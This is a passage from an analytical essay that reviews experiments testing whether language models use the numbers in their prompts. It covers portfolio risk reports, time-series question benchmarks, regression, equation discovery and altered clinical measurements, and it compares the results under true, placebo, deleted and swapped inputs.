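The examples of paired shares are more striking, but putting 160% of a portfolio into two shares is a mistake even if they are uncorrelated. The software may have contributed. By default, TradeArena sets each share's weight by multiplying its score by five, up to a cap. Two shares with nearly identical prices would probably get similar scores and therefore similar weights, and the rule wouldn't reduce one weight because the other was large. Xue doesn't say whether the hourly experiment used this rule. The models had to return an allocation for all 51 shares, so they may have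 set the weights directly.

### True, placebo and hidden risk reports

Xue also ran a substitution test during simulated trading, using risk reports instead of correlations. Five models made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether. In the true condition, each prompt showed how often the gate had recently cut or blocked the model's positions, along with broken limits, rejected orders and trading costs. The placebo condition kept the same fields but filled them with false values. The hidden condition left the report out.

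If a model learns from the reports, its intended weights should move closer to what the gate allows. The table gives the gap between intended and approved weights late in the test, where lower is better, and the total return:

| Model | Gap: true | Gap: placebo | Gap: hidden | Return: true | Return: placebo | Return: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.462 | 0.519 | 0.519 | −23.2% | −30.6% | −31.2% |
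| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.235 | 0.438 | 0.531 | −30.8% | −20.9% | −24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.596 | 0.573 | 0.573 | −12.5% | −27.4% | −30.6% |
| GLM-5 | 0.546 | 0.550 | 0.592 | −30.6% | −30.5% | −29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.504 | 0.592 | 0.615 | −16.9% | −27.4% | −26.6% |

Four of the five models had the smallest gap with true reports, although GLM-5's gap was barely smaller than with the placebo. Gemini's gap was 0.203 smaller with true reports than with false ones. Both reports had the same layout, so the difference suggests that Gemini used the figures and did not just become more cautious on seeing a risk report.

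The returns are much harder to interpret. Gemini returned −30.8% with true reports, but a later experiment with true reports on the same task gave −19.9%. That 11-point difference is larger than most of the differences between conditions in the table. Gemini's intended total exposure late in the test was much steadier, at 0.612 and 0.642 in the two results, compared with 0.888 under the placebo and 1.008 with no report.

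In the later experiment, Xue gave three models false reports of severe problems. Late intended exposure fell from 0.642 with true reports to 0.508 with false ones for Gemini, from 0.992 to 0.892 for Claude and from 0.938 to 0.904 for GPT-5.5. The change for GPT-5.5 is about as small as the difference between Gemini's two results with true reports, so it may be noise. Xue treats these reductions as misplaced trust in a false report, but one would also expect them from models that use the report.

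The effect was less general with 51 shares. Xue repeated the three conditions on two market crises, with twelve decisions in each, and scored how closely the intended weights matched the approved ones, where 1 is a perfect match. In the 2022 fall in technology shares, Gemini scored 0.435 with true reports, 0.098 with placebos and 0.140 with none. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the scores in the three conditions were within 0.03 of one another in both crises.

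At least one model seems to respond to the contents of a supplied input while managing a portfolio, but that doesn't show it would respond to correlations. A report that the gate has cut several positions is a fairly direct signal to ask for less, whereas to use a correlation table the model has to work out which holdings overlap and what to do about them.

### The same decision with a different correlation table

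A tester could settle whether the tables affect PortBench's portfolios by repeating a saved decision with different correlations. The date, the buy and sell signals, the news and the current holdings would stay the same, and only the prompt for the weights would change. If the weights then changed by more than they do between identical runs, the correlations affected the decision. Because the signals are fixed, the change could not have come from the model choosing different assets to buy.

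An altered table could contradict the data on past returns that the prompt also contains. The tester can avoid this by shuffling the order of Nvidia's 60 daily returns and recalculating the table. Nvidia's total return and volatility stay the same, but its correlation with Broadcom would probably fall from 0.765 to near zero. The new table is mathematically possible because it is calculated from an actual set of returns. But shuffling changes the path of Nvidia's price, so both versions of the prompt should include only the 60-day summary.

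The tester could then run the reference optimiser on both tables to see which way the weights on Nvidia and Broadcom should move. The models may not share the optimiser's goal, so it would help to run the test twice, once with the usual instructions and once with an instruction to minimise volatility. If a model kept the same weights under the usual instructions but adjusted them correctly when asked to minimise volatility, that would show it can use the correlations but had prioritised something else. If it kept the same weights both times, over many dates and tables, the claim that it ignores correlations would be well supported.

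## The same test on time series, data for equations and clinical measurements

Researchers outside finance have deleted, shuffled and replaced the numbers in their prompts. In some tests the models performed as well as before, and in others they did no better than guessing, so neither result is unique to covariance matrices.

### Questions that did not need the series

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly temperatures. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent situations, write programs that produced a suitable series for each, and write four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered 92.3% of the questions about a single series correctly when given the series, and 92.6% when given only background details such as the units and dates.

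Merrill and colleagues then tried to make the series necessary by asking about the differences between two series and discarding every question that GPT-3.5 could answer without seeing the series. GPT-4 scored 52.7% with the series and 51.3% without, while people with data science experience scored 67.0%. GPT-4 may still have had an advantage, because it had written the questions and might recognise its own style of correct answer. For 144 questions, they therefore added a wrong option that resembled the correct one but had different numbers. GPT-4 then scored 28.4% with or without the series, barely above chance, and people scored 61.7%.

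Another task in the study does provide weak evidence that models use the numbers. The models received only the values and had to choose which of four descriptions fitted them. GPT-4 got 33.5% right, against 25% for guessing. The wrong descriptions were drawn at random from the same collection as the right one, so the wording didn't reveal the answer, and the 8.5 points above guessing probably came from the series.

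### Questions that did need it

The way the questions are written explains much of this. For *MMTS-BENCH*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) first had a model write questions about real series in a single step. Accuracy on these questions without the series was about 57%, compared with 37.5% for guessing. Writing the questions in three stages lowered accuracy to 44%, and expert review lowered it to 35%, which is no better than guessing.

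On the finished benchmark, they tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with and without the series:

| Task | With the series | Without the series |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the description that fits a series, or the reverse | 93% | 27% |
| Find the most similar of four series | 62% | 25% |
| Analyse and reason about a real series | 53% | 34% |
| Identify features of an artificial series | 35% | 30% |

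This is the clearest case in which a model needed the numbers and used them. The first two tasks have four options, and without the series the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the similarity task it scored exactly 25% on each of the four kinds of question, as it would if it always chose the same letter and the correct letters were evenly spread. The difference in the last row is small, but those questions may have been too hard for Qwen to benefit from the data, since even GPT-5 with long reasoning scored only 51% on them.

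The best objection is that the model may have used very little of each series. The descriptions deliberately mention specific ranges and changes in size, so a model could match a stated maximum to the largest number in the list. One of Yin and colleagues' experiments supports this. They trained a smaller model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about time series, then added a line of summary figures to the prompt, such as each series' minimum and maximum. The model's accuracy at finding the series that fitted a description rose from 24% to 60%, but its accuracy on the reasoning questions stayed at 37%.

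The similarity task also allows a shortcut. Two of its three wrong options are the segments least like the target, so a model might rule them out by comparing average levels. Guessing between the remaining two options would then score 50%, not far below Qwen's 62%.

Another way to make a model need the series to answer a question is to choose the series' contents at random. For *QuAnTS*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025) used a program to pick a random sequence of four human actions, write questions about it and generate matching body movements. A model can't work out which action came last from general knowledge, just as it can't work out the correlation between two unnamed assets that way.

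### Replacing the series

In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (2026), Chen, Ni and colleagues tested four systems made for questions about time series, using 2,600 questions from public benchmarks. They compared deleting the series with several kinds of substitution, in which they shuffled its values, replaced each value with the average, replaced the values with random noise or zeros, or swapped in the series from another question. All four systems were built on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading models.

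One task was to decide whether a series contained an anomaly. Without the series, every system defaulted to one answer. Three answered "normal" to all 285 questions and scored 45.6%. ChatTS answered "anomalous" every time and scored 54.4%, because slightly more than half of the series contained an anomaly.

On questions about patterns such as trends and cycles, ChatTS scored 59.9% with the series and 59.2% without it, but 30.5% of its answers changed. Among the questions with a valid answer in both conditions, 14.1% went from right to wrong and 12.8% from wrong to right. These shifts nearly cancelled out in the average score, although some of the changes may have been noise.

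The swapped series give the best evidence of use. For some questions that compare two series, Chen and colleagues could calculate the correct answer after the swap, and in 67 cases it was different from the original one. These are the numbers of replies that matched each answer:

| System | New correct answer | Old correct answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTS | 45 | 11 | 11 |
| TimeOmni-1 | 42 | 16 | 9 |
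| TimeOmni-VL | 42 | 12 | 13 |
| Time-MQA | 30 | 18 | 19 |

A system that ignored the series would not be expected to favour the new answer. Three of the systems clearly favoured it, but Time-MQA's split of 30 to 18 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11).

ChatTS gave the new correct answer 83% of the time across all substitutions, but 67% of the time for swaps. The overall figure is misleadingly high because replacing the values with averages or zeros turns each series into a flat line, which makes it obvious how to answer a question about which series varies more. In a separate run, special training raised Time-MQA's share of new correct answers from 17% to 44% across all substitutions, but only from 19 to 20 of the 67 swaps.

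A model could read the numbers correctly and still give the wrong answer. When asked which of two series had the larger range, TimeOmni-1 calculated ranges of 14 and 7.29 but then chose the series with the smaller range.

In the forecasting results, TimeOmni-1 depended heavily on the series for the general level of its forecasts, but it did better when it couldn't see the ups and downs. Its average error, relative to that of a simple forecast, was 1.74 with the original series, 26.8 with a swapped one and 17.4 with none. Replacing every value with the average reduced the error to 1.32. Similarly, a portfolio rule may use the volatilities and do worse when it tries to use the correlations.

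### Dates as a way into memory

Newer models can use a supplied number to retrieve information learned in training. Huang, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Put the World Back* (November 2026) by changing the times attached to events. In one task, the model was given a table of a basketball game's events in order, with one missing, along with the score and each team's chance of winning. It had to choose the missing event from four options. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 chose correctly in 98.0% of cases with the clock times and 94.7% without them. The times added little because the events were already in order and the table marked the gap.

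A second task used news from GDELT, a database of world events. The model received six to eight news summaries, a series of scores for conflict and cooperation, and the times of the events in random order. It had to put the events in order. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 52% with the full dates and times, 40% when it was given only the number of hours between them, and 12% with no times at all. With the full dates, it most often recalled when a story had happened and matched it to a date on the list. With only the intervals, it more often matched the tone of each story to the scores.

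Without times, the model scored 12%, while guessing would score 25%. Much of that gap comes from missing answers, because the model didn't lean towards any option in 42% of these runs. If it had guessed in the rest, it would have scored about 14%. The fall to 12% is therefore weaker evidence that the model needed the dates than it seems. Sonnet 5 scored 43% without any times, probably because it remembered the events better.

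Huang and colleagues also gave the events in the news task real dates that belonged to other events. GLM-5.3-Flash used these dates but seldom checked them. Its score fell to 32%, and it detected the mismatch in only about a third of runs. In the basketball task, it detected wrong times in 1% of runs.

### Removing the language model or the text

Some forecasting studies keep the series and remove the language model instead. According to *Chronicle* (2026), Tan and colleagues (2024) did this with three leading systems and found that the language models gave no convincing improvement. Resetting the models' weights before training made no difference.

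Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, repeated the comparison with 8 billion observations and GPT-2, a model from 2019. In one version of their system, GPT-2 with its original training gave the lowest error on six of ten familiar datasets and six of seven new ones. It beat GPT-2 with random weights on all seventeen, but that comparison is weak because using no language model did too. These studies test whether knowledge from text helps with forecasting, not whether a chat model uses a series in its prompt.

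*Semantics or Structure?* (2026) shows that such an ablation can easily remove too much. Three forecasting systems had improved when they received news and reports alongside a time series. Changing the content of the text made no measurable difference to any of them. The improvement came from a column of numbers that the dataset supplied with the text, and turning off the text had also removed that column.

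### Learning a rule from pairs of numbers

Suppose a prompt lists the pairs (1, 5.2), (2, 8.9) and (3, 12.6) and asks for the output when the input is 4, a task statisticians call regression. The outputs rise by 3.7 each time, so the answer is 16.3. A model couldn't work out that number without the pairs, so one that regularly gets such questions right must be using them.

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 could do this without extra training. Their predictions rivalled those of linear regression and gradient boosting, two standard methods that fit a rule to data. As the number of examples grew, the strongest models came close to the best method a tester could have picked with hindsight. This is good evidence that the models used the examples, since adding more should not steadily help a model that does not use them.

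This is weaker evidence that the models found the rule, because a model could instead look for the most similar input and adjust its output slightly, which works well when there are many examples. Asking about an input far outside the range of the examples would help to distinguish the two methods. For an input of 40, the rule gives 149.5, while copying the nearest example gives 12.6.

Real data raise the problem of familiar names again. If the columns are floor area and house price, a model can make a fair guess with no examples at all. *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024) sets out four prompts that separate this knowledge from the data:

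| Prompt | Column names | Examples | What a good score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Real | Correct | Knowledge, data or both |
| Anonymous | "Feature 1", "Output" | Correct | The model learned from the numbers |
| Randomised | Real | Random outputs | The model relied on knowledge |
| Direct question | Real | None | Knowledge is enough |

A model that follows the examples should score badly on the randomised prompt, just as it should when film reviews are given the wrong labels. A lower score on the anonymous prompt is harder to interpret. When there are few examples, a model can sensibly rely on knowing that larger houses usually cost more, so it may do worse when it can't apply that knowledge, even if it was using the numbers all along.

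The same four prompts would work for portfolio questions. A tester could show or hide the real fund names, provide a correct covariance matrix, a random one or none, and score every reply against the original answer.

### Recovering an equation from data

In equation discovery, a model receives a table of measurements and must find the formula behind it. A common test set contains 120 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. *LLM-SR* (2024) found that a system using GPT-3.5 reached a low error on these problems within very few attempts, often on the first, but took longer on new problems.

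The paper also measured how predictable the equations were to Mixtral, an open model, from the scientific description alone. The Feynman equations were much more predictable than the new ones. This test amounts to a restricted condition, because Mixtral received no data. It shows that a model could recite the Feynman formulas, though it may still check them against the table.

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) tries to prevent recitation with 239 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), 111 of these are known equations solved for a different variable, and the other 128 combine known scientific terms with invented ones. When Llama-3.1-8B attempted both this benchmark and the Feynman problems, its error fell suddenly on the Feynman problems. *LLM-SRBench* interprets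 this as a sign of memory, but the error could also fall suddenly if the formula is short, because one lucky guess would be enough.

Rearranging an equation only partly prevents a model from answering without the data. The period of a pendulum is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Solving for g gives g = 4π²L/T², which is also in many textbooks, and a model that knows the formula for T can derive it without any measurements. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the benchmark, acknowledges that its transformed equations can keep recognisable patterns and that the task descriptions can give useful hints.

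The invented terms are a better test of whether a model uses the data. Suppose the force on a spring is the usual −kx plus an invented term. A model can recall −kx, but it needs the measurements to find the invented term, unless that term is easy to guess. Changing the known law itself would be a stricter test. A tester could keep the description of a falling object but generate the distances with time raised to the power 1.8 instead of 2. An answer with the exponent 1.8 would show that the model had fitted the data instead of reciting the law.

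### Images and measurements in medicine

Medical questions often combine a written case with a scan or a set of measurements, and the text alone may be enough to answer them. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), removing the images caused scores to drop steeply on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine but left them stable on questions from the journal JAMA, so using either benchmark alone would have been misleading.

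Asadi and colleagues report that for every combination of model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. This comparison makes the images seem less useful than they are, because the accuracy without images includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 45% without images and 80% with them on four-option questions. The images add 35 points, which is less than 45. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the images account for 35 of the 55 points above chance.

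Testers can also change a patient's details so that the right answer changes. A doctor should not prescribe metformin, a diabetes drug, if the patient's kidney filtration rate is below 30, but can if the rate is 80 and nothing else rules it out. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) made such changes to questions about the safety of medicines. Across 28 models, average accuracy was 57.7% when the new details made a warning necessary and 37.1% when they made it unnecessary. Twenty-five of the models were more accurate when a warning was necessary. Accuracy on the altered cases was 18.5 points lower than on questions that followed the standard guidelines (95% interval 12.6 to 24.0).

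A habit of warning would explain part of the imbalance but not all of the errors, because a model that always warned would be right whenever a warning was needed. Some caution may be deliberate, since a needless warning usually does less harm than a missing one. The patient details in such questions also don't have to be numbers, so the result is stronger evidence of a general difficulty with changed facts than of a specific difficulty with measurements.

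*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) warns against treating an unchanged answer as a sign of reliability. A heavily compressed model may rarely change its answer because it fails to detect changes in the case. A directional test would reveal this failure.

*Vital Trace* (2026) uses measurements directly. One of its tests raises a low blood pressure to 75, and another raises blood oxygen to 95% when it is below 92%. The model passes if its estimate of the patient's risk falls. All four standard changes are improvements, so a model that lowered its estimate after any change would always pass. Adding cases in which the measurements get worse would detect such a model.

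*DeVisE* (2025) offers a way to do this with 166,731 altered hospital notes. Each note has one item changed, such as heart rate, temperature or age, and the vital signs cover five levels of severity. However, changing only one item can produce an unlikely patient, such as one with blue lips and a normal oxygen level, and a model may then be right to give the new figure less weight.

Measurements can also be redundant. *MMTA* (2026) describes a model that predicted patients' outcomes from hospital records just as well after it was retrained without the series of vital signs, because the written report and the chest X-ray carried more of the relevant information. As with the retrained image classifiers, this shows what the vital signs could contribute, but not whether the original model relied on them.

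### Long inputs and long reasoning

Giving a model more time to reason can decide whether it uses the numbers at all. Yin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings. These are its results on the similarity task, where guessing scores 25%, and on the questions about real series:

| Task | Minimal reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Match series of the same length | 84% | 98% |
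| Match a smoothed series | 67% | 81% |
| Find a pattern within a longer series | 53% | 60% |
| Match a reversed series | 26% | 86% |
| Analyse and reason about a real series | 56% | 72% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored at chance on questions about reversed series. Deleting the series would have barely changed its score, so a tester might have concluded that the model couldn't use the numbers. With high reasoning, the same model got most of these questions right, and it would have had nothing to compare without the series.

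Longer reasoning doesn't always help. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, its score on reversed series rose from 35% to 52%, but on questions requiring a numeric answer, the share of its answers within 10% of the correct value fell from 35% to 31%.

The effect of input length is less clear. On MMTS-Bench, accuracy had almost no correlation with the length of the series (below 0.08 in absolute value). Much longer inputs can stop a model from answering. In the tests reported in *OpenTSLM* (2025), most models that received sensor readings as text repeated the readings or started counting instead of naming the activity. GPT-4o scored 2.95 out of 100 on this task when given the text and 10.83 when given a plot of the same readings.

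GPT-4o is now an old model, and it scored poorly even from the plot, so length was not its only difficulty. Still, the failure is the reverse of format matching, because these models had the numbers but couldn't produce an answer in the required form. The same may have happened to Kimi-K2.6 when it received a covariance matrix.
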